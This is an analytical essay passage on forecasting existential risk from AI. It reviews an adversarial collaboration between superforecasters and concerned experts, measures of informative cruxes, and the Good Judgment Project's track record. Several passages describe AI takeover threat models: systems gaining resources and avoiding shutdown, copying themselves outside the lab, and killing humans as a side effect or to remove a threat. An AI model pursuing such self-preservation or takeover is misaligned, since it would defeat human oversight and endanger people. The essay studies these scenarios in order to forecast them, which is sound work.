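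It isn't unusual for such a project to end with most people near where they began. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that no one's had, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Some of those scholars had run studies together and could look at new results. FRI's participants mostly had each other's arguments, and an argument that someone has already heard and rejected gives them little reason to change a forecast.

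### How well the camps understood each other

At the end, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side and compared the answers. The sceptics argued that extinction needs many things to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, that the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical, and that people would probably bring a dangerous system under control. The concerned participants gave much the same points in their summary of the sceptics' case. The sceptics also correctly identified the concerned participants' arguments that AI was advancing faster than forecasters had expected, that nobody knew how to align it, and that commercial incentives push developers to be careless. They included the argument from instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to AI systems with very different goals.

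Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence in their summary, and "strong" evidence in their conclusion, that the dispute does not come from poor engagement, weak participants or misunderstanding. "Moderate" seems right, because FRI judged the similarity of the lists itself and did not ask participants whether the other camp had understood them. Some said unprompted that it had not. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group.

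A reader commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned case left out the first argument on the concerned camp's own list. That argument was that *survival* needs many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The omission matters because this is the exact reverse of the sceptics' leading argument. A firmer test of whether each side understands the other would have participants write the other side's case at length, then ask members of that side to tell the imitations from cases their own side wrote.

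### Agreement that nobody recruited for

FRI picked people who would disagree about catastrophe by 2100, but did not pick them for their answers to other questions. Recruitment is therefore a poor explanation for any agreement between the camps on those other questions. That makes such agreement more informative than the main gap, although it comes from only 22 people.

The two groups agreed most clearly that powerful AI was likely by 2100. FRI defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that someone would develop it by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

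The sceptics did expect a much slower path from powerful AI to AI that runs the world. FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Some sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks that would still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars. Others thought robots would lag well behind software, or that societies would choose not to use the AI they had built. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being in wide use, compared with 4% among the concerned.

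FRI also asked about a wider group of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction through AI (whether deliberate, accidental or through human misuse), a halving of the population, and a fall in average self-rated well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
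| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

FRI reports totals of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned, which are 100% minus the last row. The sceptics' three periods add up to almost 40%, but the medians of parts need not sum to the median of the whole. On this view, the camps disagree more about when AI will go badly than about whether it will.

But the outcomes differ enormously in severity, and the two camps assign them different probabilities. For the period to 2100, the median sceptic gave 0.02% to AI deliberately causing extinction, while the median concerned participant gave 12%. For a large fall in well-being through human misuse of AI, the sceptic's figure was higher, at 4% against 2%. Similar totals may therefore describe rather different futures. Nobody has a track record of forecasting over a thousand years, so the totals are better read as descriptions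 of attitudes than as estimates.

The main gap probably doesn't come only from disagreement over whether a few people would survive in remote places, because the camps also disagreed about disasters that kill most people. FRI asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median rose to 1%, about ten times their figure for existential catastrophe, and the concerned median was 32%. The ratio between the two medians was much smaller than for existential catastrophe, but still large.

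### Many steps to extinction, or many steps to survival

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how far to trust a theoretical argument. The sceptics tended to break extinction into a series of steps. Someone must build a superintelligent system, it must acquire harmful goals, people must fail to notice or stop it, and it must then kill everyone. If there are five such steps, each with a 50% chance given the ones before, the risk is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

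Many in the concerned group started instead from what humanity needs to survive: researchers must solve alignment, companies must use the solution, governments must restrain reckless actors, and so on. If survival requires five such things, each again with an even chance, its probability is 3% and the risk is 97%. Both calculations use the same arithmetic but assume different default outcomes, and neither justifies its assumption.

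Rosenberg and colleagues describe the two groups as having different worldviews. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continent. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether it would be more extraordinary for humanity to die out or to survive alongside something smarter.

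They also disagreed about whether an AI's goals would lead it to kill everyone. One sceptic asked who would try to eradicate cockroaches from every inch of the Earth, and others argued that only a small share of possible goals would call for killing everyone. The concerned participants replied that an AI system might wipe out humans without wishing to harm them, either as a side effect of taking the resources they live on or to remove a possible threat.

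Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret the concerned camp's greater trust in long arguments. One objected that nobody can call it a worldview without knowing whether these people reason the same way about other subjects, since doing so only about AI could be special pleading. Another thought the subject itself explained the difference, because someone who predicts a break with all precedent has to offer a theory and can't simply point to the record, as someone who expects no break can.

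A third reader accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned group's case, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever forces people to make them. The reader added that an argument is probably not good enough if it fails to move a group of smart people with good predictive records. That has some force as a general rule, but much less here, because FRI recruited the sceptics from people who had spent months in the XPT and still put the risk below 1%. Any superforecaster whom the arguments *had* persuaded was ineligible for the sceptical group. Likewise, FRI would hardly have invited the concerned participants if the sceptical case had already convinced them.

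### Measuring what a question would change

The participants' main task was to find cruxes. A crux is a question that resolves sooner, here mostly by 2030, and whose answer would change a person's forecast on the long-run question. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned the best into 33 questions and asked participants to spend about ten minutes forecasting each. It also asked for about an hour's work on each of four more detailed questions, one of which ran to 2070.

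For every crux, participants gave the chance that it would happen, *c*, and their probability of catastrophe if it did, *p*₁. FRI then worked out *p*₀, the probability if it did not happen, from the person's present forecast *p*. A consistent forecaster must satisfy

*p* = *c* *p*₁ + (1 − *c*) *p*₀,

because today's forecast has to be the average of the forecasts one might hold later, weighted by how likely each is.

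Rosenberg and colleagues measure how informative a crux is by its *value of information*. This is the improvement that a person can expect in their score on the long-run question from learning how the crux turned out. The score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever actually happens. If someone moves from *b* to *a*, the expected improvement, judged by the new belief, is

*D*(*a*, *b*) = *a* log(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)),

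with logarithms to base 10. The value of information averages this over the two possible answers:

VOI = *c* *D*(*p*₁, *p*) + (1 − *c*) *D*(*p*₀, *p*).

A concerned participant at 25% might give a crux a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the forecast will fall to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the forecast will rise to 29.7%. The weighted average is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%, which matches the original forecast, as it should. The move to 6.2% is worth about 0.054 and the move to 29.7% about 0.0025, so the value of information is 0.2 × 0.054 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or roughly 0.013.

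To interpret this number, one has to compare it with the most that any question could be worth to the same person, which is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. At 25%, that maximum is about 0.244, so the crux is worth about 5% of it. Rosenberg and colleagues constructed this example to match their data, in which each person's most informative question was worth a median of 5.3% of the maximum among the concerned and 9.5% among the sceptics. It's hard to say whether 5% is good, because nobody seems to have applied the measure to AI forecasts before.

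In absolute terms the sceptics' questions were worth far less, which follows from the arithmetic of small probabilities. If an event has probability *c* and would raise a forecast from *p* to *p*₁, then *p* must be at least *c* *p*₁, so *c* cannot exceed *p*/*p*₁. Someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, and at most a 0.5% chance to reaching the concerned camp's 20%. Anyone who thought either rise more likely than that would have to raise their forecast today. A consistent sceptic at 0.1% therefore cannot name a likely event that would alarm them, although people sometimes complain that sceptics don't.

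The concerned have more room to expect a large change in their own forecasts. Someone who puts the risk at 25% can consistently expect, with a probability of up to 75%, that their forecast will end up close to zero. If events that both camps considered likely beforehand bring them together by 2030, it will probably be because the concerned lowered their forecasts.

### The question that brings the camps closest

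A question can be very informative for two people and still leave them as far apart as before. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculate the *value of discrimination*, the amount by which two people can expect their disagreement to shrink once they know the answer. They measure disagreement between forecasts *a* and *b* by asking how much each person would gain in score by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. Adding the two gains gives

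(*a* − *b*) × (log odds of *a* − log odds of *b*).

The value of discrimination is two people's present disagreement minus their expected disagreement once the crux resolves. They usually also disagree about how likely the crux is, so FRI takes the geometric mean of their odds. A crux with a positive value is called convergent, and one with a negative value is called divergent.

By this measure, the best question was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can make effective plans to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. FRI compared each sceptic with each concerned participant, and this question, in its quick or detailed version, was the strongest convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. The runner-up was the strongest for seven.

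The middle pair in FRI's ranking consisted of a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe by 2100, present forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If the finding is positive | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If there is no such finding | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

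The geometric mean of the two groups' odds puts the chance of the finding at 22%, which makes the expected reduction in their disagreement 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues report this as 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points, apparently by taking 5.35% of the original difference. Averaging the two later differences directly gives 21.7 points, so the reduction is nearer 1.0. Both figures are small, even though this was one of the best questions that 22 people and a research team had found in two months.

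A positive finding would raise both forecasts, but Yael's would rise by much more, so the gap between them would widen in percentage points. The gap would narrow only if there were no such finding, because Yael's forecast would then fall while Blake's stayed the same.

The expected convergence also depends on whose probability for the finding one uses. Yael's present 22.9% is already the average of her possible later forecasts, so with her own 31.5% for the finding, the expected difference is still 22.7 points, and she should expect no convergence in percentage points. With Blake's 15%, the expected difference falls to 20.9 points. Blake expects Yael to move towards him because he thinks she overestimates the chance of the finding. The expected convergence therefore comes largely from their disagreement about METR. Another pair, Flint and Riley, gave the finding 1% and 55%, and FRI calculates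 that the same question would resolve 23% of their disagreement.

A fact can settle a dispute for both people, whatever the answer turns out to be, only if they agree about what each answer would mean and disagree only about which is coming. Most discussions of "finding the crux" seem to imagine this kind of disagreement, but FRI found little of it. For example, the concerned gave a median 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%, with no overlap between the two camps' ranges. But people also disagreed about what such growth would mean. Across both camps, ten thought it would indicate higher risk, eight lower risk, and four neither. Some took it to mean that very powerful AI had arrived, and others that people had managed to control it.

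Six questions had no value for the median member of either camp. They included whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release.

### Each camp listens to its own

The table gives median forecasts on some of the questions that mattered most to one camp or the other. The camps' initial medians for catastrophe, before taking into account any of the events in these questions, were 0.10% and 25%.

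| Event by 2030 | Chance, sceptics | Chance, concerned | Risk if it happens, sceptics | Risk if it happens, concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median XPT superforecaster puts the AI risk at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.10% | 6% |
| METR or a similar group makes the finding described above | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
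| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to kill everyone will exist by 2100 | 20% | 40% | 0.75% | 25% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned camp accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 0.10% | 2% |

For each camp, the most informative question was whether people like its own members would change their minds. If alignment researchers did, the median forecast in the concerned camp would fall to about a quarter of its original value. The median sceptic's forecast would stay the same, and seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change theirs at all. If superforecasters became alarmed, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, while the concerned camp's would barely change.

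Rosenberg and colleagues don't think this is just deference, because if people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, something has probably happened that would have changed yours too. One sceptic said that the alignment researchers' current reasons for worry didn't convince him, so their later reasons for being less worried might not either.

This is sensible, but the resulting cruxes are disappointing because they don't specify what evidence would change the trusted people's minds. The superforecaster question is also partly circular, because it depends on the median of the XPT's superforecasters in 2030, and nine of the sceptics belong to that group.

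The most divergent crux also concerned the alignment researchers. Riley, who put the risk at 30%, would drop to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic who put it at one in a billion, would stay there in either case. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to halve their estimates, so the pair can expect to be about 33 points apart in 2030 instead of 30.

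Later agreement within a camp should count for less than it seems to. If superforecasters are still unworried in 2030, most sceptics will feel confirmed, while the concerned will think the superforecasters are still making the same mistake. An event that both camps had agreed beforehand to treat as a warning would be much stronger evidence.

### How firm the conditional forecasts are

All these calculations rest on people's guesses about how they would react to events that haven't happened, and there's little evidence that anyone can make such guesses well. FRI twice asked how likely existential catastrophe would be if AI caused two disasters, the second much larger than the first. The concerned camp's median answer was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, but 17% after about an hour's, which was below the camp's starting median. Individual answers after the longer period ranged from 6%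 to 90%, presumably because some participants pictured a world already out of control and others a world that had received a useful warning.

The METR question also appeared in two versions with slightly different wording. The concerned camp's median estimate of the chance of a positive finding was 40% in the quick version and 25% in the detailed one.

People may not react as they predict either. Concerned participants mostly didn't expect particular AI policies to change their forecasts much, yet several lowered their forecasts that same spring because policymakers had begun to take notice.

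With only 11 people in each camp, the Forecasting Research Institute could not reliably rank many of the cruxes. Its replication package, *adversarial-collab*, contains each participant's conditional forecasts under an alias, so anyone can check how much a result depends on one or two people. Checking which results hold without the two sceptical experts would also be useful.

### Reading the cruxes before 2030

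Most of the questions have deadlines at the start or end of 2030. A question can resolve "yes" at any time before its deadline, but it usually can't resolve "no" until then, although a "no" becomes more likely as the years pass. For the METR question, the expected convergence depends on a "no", so it comes late.

An early "yes" needs careful checking against FRI's terms, which require an evaluator to conclude that leading models have all three abilities after seeing them in real conditions or close simulations. A model copying itself in a test, or an agent escaping its test environment, would not be enough. If evaluators disagree, a panel of experts has to determine what most of them believe.

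Even a clear "yes" would leave the camps far apart. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, while the median concerned participant's would stay at about 25%. Some concerned participants would worry more because dangerous AI had come sooner than they expected, and others would be reassured that the tests had caught it in time.

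## Judging what a record on geopolitical questions shows

The main reason to give extra weight to superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk is that they have beaten other forecasters on questions about world politics, which mostly closed within months. Whether that record supports a forecast about AI in 2100 depends on how they earned it, whom they beat, and how much the AI question differs from the earlier ones.

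### How the tournament found its best forecasters

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a four-year forecasting tournament. Five university-based groups recruited their own volunteers and competed to assign the most accurate probabilities to the same events. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers.

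*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years. It began with 2,246 people who had at least a bachelor's degree and had taken about two hours of psychological and political tests. They answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. The 199 questions that closed over the two years stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. Forecasters could revise an answer until the question closed, and each score was averaged over the days the question was open.

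The researchers randomly assigned people to different conditions. Some received 45 minutes of training in probability and some worked in teams, and both improved accuracy. After the first year, the researchers put the five best performers from each of 12 conditions, roughly the top 2%, into five elite teams. These 60 people were the first superforecasters.

The first year's top 2% beat every other group by a wide margin on the second year's questions. Among two thousand people, some will come out on top by luck, but if accuracy were only luck, the top 2% would have done no better than anyone else in the second year, and only about one in fifty of them would have reached the top 2% again. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found no sign of their scores falling back towards the average, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports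 that superforecasters resisted this fall two years in a row.

According to Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65. With that correlation, if scores followed a bell curve, only about a quarter of the top 2% would be in the top 2% again a year later. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, but the gap between a quarter and 70% is large enough to suggest that being on elite teams helped superforecasters keep their status.

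The design can't separate the effect of the teams from the skill of their members, because the researchers didn't keep a comparison group of equally good forecasters working as before. The superforecasters also put in far more effort. They made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, and answered 95 questions each, compared with 61. Mellers and her co-authors call superforecasters "partly discovered and partly created", which seems right.

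The table gives Brier scores from the second year, for questions that stayed open at least a month. The project's scores run from 0 to 2, so the figures here are half the published ones, which puts them on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without training | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Ordinary teams with training | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
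| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Constant revision can't explain much of the superforecasters' lead in the first week, when there was little news to react to. Their forecasts that week were about as accurate as those that untrained individuals made in the last week. Kokotajlo cites a similar result for all four years, in which superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than regular forecasters were 100 days ahead.

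The superforecasters were clearly good at this kind of question, but it took many questions to show it. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, advise organisers with enough resources to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and pick the top 2%. Atanasov, Witkowski and Mellers (2024) warn that studies with fewer questions may identify the best people less reliably. Nobody can use this method to pick people who are accurate about 2100, because questions about 2100 won't resolve for decades.

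### The comparison with intelligence analysts

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they beat professional intelligence analysts who could read secret reports by 30%. The claim goes back to a November 2013 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, which cited an unnamed participant in the project. The nearest thing to a published basis for it is a later comparison by IARPA's programme manager, Seth Goldstein, and his colleagues. That comparison covered 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, fewer than a fifth of which had closed when Ignatius wrote his column.

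Goldstein's team compared the Good Judgment Project's best method with a prediction market on the same events. Intelligence analysts in that market traded contracts that paid out if an event happened, so the price worked as a probability. The project's forecasts were 34.7% more accurate, but they came from a pool that combined ordinary forecasters and superforecasters. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, cited the result as a win for superforecasters over analysts, and many others repeated the claim. In 2022 a representative of Good Judgment Inc. confirmed that the comparison had not included a superforecaster-only pool.

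The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. The project gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1, which usually improves such a pool. The analysts' forecasts were combined only through their market price. Goldstein's team chose the project's winning formula after seeing the results, though several other formulas came within 2% of it.

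Arb's *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) found that, in the same study, the project's own prediction market had done about as well as the analysts' market, and a plain average of the project's forecasters had done notably worse. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run Arb, a research consultancy, returned to the subject in IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023). They put the advantage in a fair comparison at 10%, too small to be statistically significant. Most of the famous gap therefore seems to come from the way the project combined its forecasts.

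Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who are on the staff of Good Judgment Inc., give a partial answer in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*. They point out that superforecasters had their own market in the tournament's fourth year, and that on that year's questions it was about as accurate as the pooling formula that had beaten the analysts the year before. If both results hold generally, a market of superforecasters would have beaten the analysts too. But the inference combines two comparisons made in different years on different questions, and they accept that no direct comparison exists.

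It's also unclear whether the analysts were using their expertise. Intelligence analysts specialise, and one reader of Arb's review wondered whether a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Some may have treated the market as a game or a break from work. They also weren't used to scoring their forecasts. Friedman and Zeckhauser note in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that the US intelligence agencies did not systematically check the accuracy of their estimates.

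Analysts normally write reports, and these are even harder to score, because someone has to decide what probability a word like "likely" stands for. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* describes a study in which readers estimated the probabilities implied by real intelligence reports. Reading the reports did not, on average, make the readers' own forecasts more accurate. But readers who forecast well also attributed more accurate forecasts to the reports. The correlation was 0.98, so Arb doubts that the scores measured the reports themselves, though the study had only five readers.

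### The comparison with subject experts

In a review that took about two person-weeks, Arb searched for every study comparing skilled generalists with experts and found surprisingly few. Leech and Yagudin were 99% sure that good forecasters beat the general public and 95% sure that they beat simple statistical models, but found much less evidence that forecasters beat experts. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well.

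The largest comparison covered 217 questions about infectious disease. Experienced forecasters were about 3% more accurate than the average of the experts, and experts who also had forecasting experience did best. In IFP's article, Leech and Yagudin add that the experts in the study had all volunteered to forecast, so ordinary experts might have done worse. They suspect the best forecasters have an advantage of 10% or more over experts with no training in probability, but they know of too little research to say whether top forecasters beat top experts.

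Warren Hatch, of Good Judgment Inc., objected that most of the studies in Arb's review did not include superforecasters. This is a fair objection to the conclusion that superforecasters are no better than experts. But it also means those studies can't show that superforecasters are better, which leaves that claim with very little support.

Some evidence comes from outside politics and medicine. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2016) summarises a study in which academics, students and others predicted how different incentives would change people's performance in an experiment. Twenty undergraduates averaged together did about as well as twenty experts. Non-experts who did well on the first half of the experiment did as well as experts on the second half. In this study, measured accuracy was a better guide than credentials, but it was measured on very similar questions in the same experiment.

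The evidence from individual cases is mixed. Metaculus users predicted American COVID-19 cases and deaths better than a panel of experts did. US intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine "notable" in early December 2021, but Metaculus users didn't put it above 50% until mid-February 2022. Neither case is specifically about superforecasters.

Much of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. The Good Judgment Project's researchers tested their own methods, although IARPA scored all five groups by the same measure. Good Judgment Inc. sells superforecasters' predictions, and its staff wrote the reply about the analysts. Goldstein worked for the agency that had paid for the tournament. Yagudin helps lead the forecasting group Samotsvety, so readers might expect him to favour forecasters, which makes his sceptical reviews more persuasive.

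Superforecasters plausibly have a modest advantage over experts. But an advantage of 3% or 10% in Brier score, on questions where both groups are reasonably good, is far from enough to show that one group is right when their probabilities differ eightfold.

### From 102 days to 78 years

| | Good Judgment Project questions | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Open for 102 days on average | 78 years from the XPT |
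| Feedback | Scores and rankings during the tournament | None on the question itself |
| Base rate | Often a record of similar events | No previous cases |
| Useful knowledge | Politics and current affairs | Probably AI as well |
| Size of the probability | Sensible answers mostly between 10% and 90% | Panel medians of 0.38% and 3% |

The questions Good Judgment Inc. has since asked its superforecasters stayed open longer, for 214 days on average, but 78 years is more than 130 times that.

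Accuracy fell with distance even within the original tournament. The superforecasters' average score (lower is better) was 0.035 in the last week of a question and 0.125 in the first. Most of that difference reflects news that arrived in between. It doesn't follow that accuracy keeps falling at the same rate, or that the superforecasters' lead disappears at some fixed date. Kokotajlo gives the example of weather forecasting, where information about today's weather is useless within days but information about the climate is useful for decades. Some questions about 2100 may be easier to forecast than next month's oil price, and there is no obvious way to tell whether AI risk is one of them.

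Tetlock's earlier research used longer-range forecasts, of up to five years. He recruited 284 experts and commentators, who made about 82,000 predictions over roughly two decades ending in 2003, according to Quillette's *Inside the Superforecasters* (2015). The questions included whether apartheid would end without violence and whether Mikhail Gorbachev would fall in a coup. In his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that the experts struggled to beat simple statistical rules. Many did worse than they would have by giving every possible outcome the same probability, and extending recent trends beat all of them.

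Kokotajlo concludes from this research that geopolitical events are somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much harder to predict at five, ten or twenty. That is a reason to doubt the experts' long-run forecasts, but not much reason to prefer the superforecasters'. Nobody had identified any superforecasters when Tetlock ran the study, so it can't show that they would have done better at five years.

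The worst performers in the book explained everything with one big idea and were confident about their long-term forecasts. Tetlock called them hedgehogs, and called the more eclectic thinkers, who did better, foxes. The hedgehog description could fit people on both sides of the debate about AI risk. Many of the worried AI experts rely on a single theory about how advanced systems would behave, and someone who answers every question about AI with the rule that the world changes slowly is also relying on one big idea.

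In 2023 Tetlock and three co-authors published scores for even longer-range forecasts, which he had collected in 1988 and 1997. The forecasts covered the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Both are rare, so a forecaster who always expected no change would usually have been right. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster with time on the topics where specialists had no advantage at short range. The generalists were not superforecasters, so this is not a test of the XPT's panels, but it is a case where knowing the subject helped with long-range forecasts about a dangerous technology.

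Newer data won't fill the gap soon. FRI's ForecastBench benchmark compares AI systems with human forecasters. In 2026 superforecasters led, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, but only a fraction of the questions had resolved, and most of those had the shortest horizons.

The lack of feedback is a problem for both panels. Experts tend to predict accurately when they get regular, clear feedback, as Mellers, Baker and colleagues note of weather forecasters, bridge players and bookmakers. The superforecasters got similar feedback in the tournament, through running scores and a public ranking of the best. On AI, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Short-run AI questions can supply some resolved forecasts, as the XPT's have begun to, but they give feedback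 only on short-run judgement.

The superforecasters' knowledge of politics also helped them. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 of the project's participants and more than 150,000 forecasts. The best forecasters were more open-minded and better at spotting patterns, and they spent longer on each question. They also knew more about politics than other participants. Superforecasters therefore had a good deal of the knowledge that the tournament rewarded, although people often describe them as generalists who win without subject knowledge.

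Forecasting AI takes more technical knowledge than forecasting geopolitics. Arb gave a 40% chance that expertise would greatly improve forecasts in complex fields like machine learning. To predict what larger models will be able to do, a forecaster probably has to understand how models have improved so far. Results on the disease questions suggest that experienced forecasters can learn enough about a new subject to forecast about as well as experts, but those questions had short horizons and plenty of data.

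### Why rare events reveal so little

Suppose two people forecast the same event at 3% and 0.38%, the XPT's medians for extinction from AI, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores are 0.0009 and 0.000014, so the lower forecast scores better by about 0.0009. In the second year of the geopolitical tournament, the superforecasters' first-week lead over ordinary trained teams was 0.075, more than 80 times as large. A record made up of such leads is almost no evidence of whether someone can tell 3% from 0.38%, though it can show that they are good at telling 30% from 60%.

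Many rare events together would be more informative. If each event has probability *p* and the events are independent, the chance that none of *n* events happens is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Let *a* be the higher forecast and *b* the lower. A run of *n* non-events is then

((1 − *b*) / (1 − *a*))ⁿ

times as likely if the lower forecast is right. This is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the run favours one forecast over the other. For 3% and 0.38%, each non-event multiplies it by 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.027. Reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 takes 113 non-events in a row.

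| Pair of forecasts | Difference in Brier score after a non-event | Non-events needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 0.12% (existential catastrophe, 2023 camps) | 0.04 | 14 |
| 12% and 2.13% (AI catastrophe, XPT) | 0.014 | 29 |
| 3% and 0.38% (AI extinction, XPT) | 0.0009 | 113 |
| 0.5% and 0.07% (nuclear extinction, XPT) | 0.00002 | 695 |

An event that happens counts for much more than one that doesn't. It is 7.9 times as likely under a 3% forecast as under a 0.38% forecast, and it would take another 78 non-events to offset that evidence. Short records of rare events are therefore very unstable, since a forecaster can look excellent for years by rounding every small risk down to almost nothing.

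Comparing average Brier scores reveals the error even more slowly. If 3% is the right probability every time, a person who says 3% will lead a person who says 0.38% by an average of only 0.0007 per question, and most of the variation comes from the few events that happen. The expected lead would reach twice its standard error, the usual rough threshold for ruling out chance, only after about 680 independent questions. The Good Judgment Project had 199 questions in its first two years, and IARPA had chosen them so that sensible answers would mostly fall between 10% and 90%.

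Very small probabilities appeared in the tournament mostly because a deadline was approaching and nothing had happened. Forecasters seem to have answered in whole percentages, so they couldn't have given a forecast of 0.38%. Participants in general were worst calibrated when they were completely certain. Forecasts made with total confidence during the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70% of the time. The superforecasters were better calibrated overall, but these errors are a reason to check anyone's near-zero forecasts separately.

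One forecasting question in 2011 was whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at around 20%, which matched the past frequency of such events, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the months passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved "yes". Trained teams did worse on this question than untrained individuals. A single question is too little evidence to compare the two methods, and forecasts of extinction can be tested against the event at most once.

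Researchers could test the panels on a few hundred questions about other rare events, such as whether a particular government will fall in a given month. The results would show who estimates small probabilities well, but not who understands AI.

The XPT's panels also tend to disagree by a larger factor about more extreme outcomes. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) uses their pandemic forecasts to estimate the yearly danger from new biotechnology. It estimates that the experts' forecasts imply 20 times as many deaths per year as the superforecasters' and 140 times the yearly extinction risk. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, although their track record is least informative about extinction risk.

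### Habits that may carry over

The superforecasters' working habits probably carry over better than their scores. One habit is starting from base rates, or how often similar things have happened. The project taught its volunteers to do this, and it was the only part of the training whose reported use had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. It should help with asteroids, where the XPT's panels nearly agreed. With AI, the hard part is choosing what counts as similar. The two camps of 2023 chose differently, and practice with base rates doesn't show which choice was better.

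Frequent updating is another good habit, but it only helps as news comes in. A superforecaster who revisits an AI forecast every few months until 2040 may well end up with a better estimate than an expert who never does. But the XPT's forecasts stopped in October 2022, so its published medians reflect whatever skill the superforecasters had at the start of a question, without the accuracy they usually gain by following it.

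Superforecasters also reason carefully about probability. Mellers, Baker and colleagues gave them laboratory problems, such as working out the chance that a woman has breast cancer after a positive scan, and they did as well as or better than ordinary forecasters and undergraduates. Earlier work also found that they were good at adjusting a probability to the length of time it covers. These skills should help them avoid some basic mistakes, like giving a specific disaster a higher probability than the broader category it belongs to. But two people whose probabilities are consistent can still disagree about the same risk, with one putting it at 0.38% and the other at 3%.

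No one has tested whether the superforecasters' lead lasts over decades, or how accurate they are on probabilities below 1% and on events with no precedent. The first question is the easiest to study. The Good Judgment Project picked its first superforecasters in 2012, so any ten-year forecasts they made that year came due in 2022. If such forecasts exist, we would learn more about long horizons by scoring them against experts' forecasts from the same time than by scoring another few hundred questions that close within months.

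## Comparing the panels' records on AI questions

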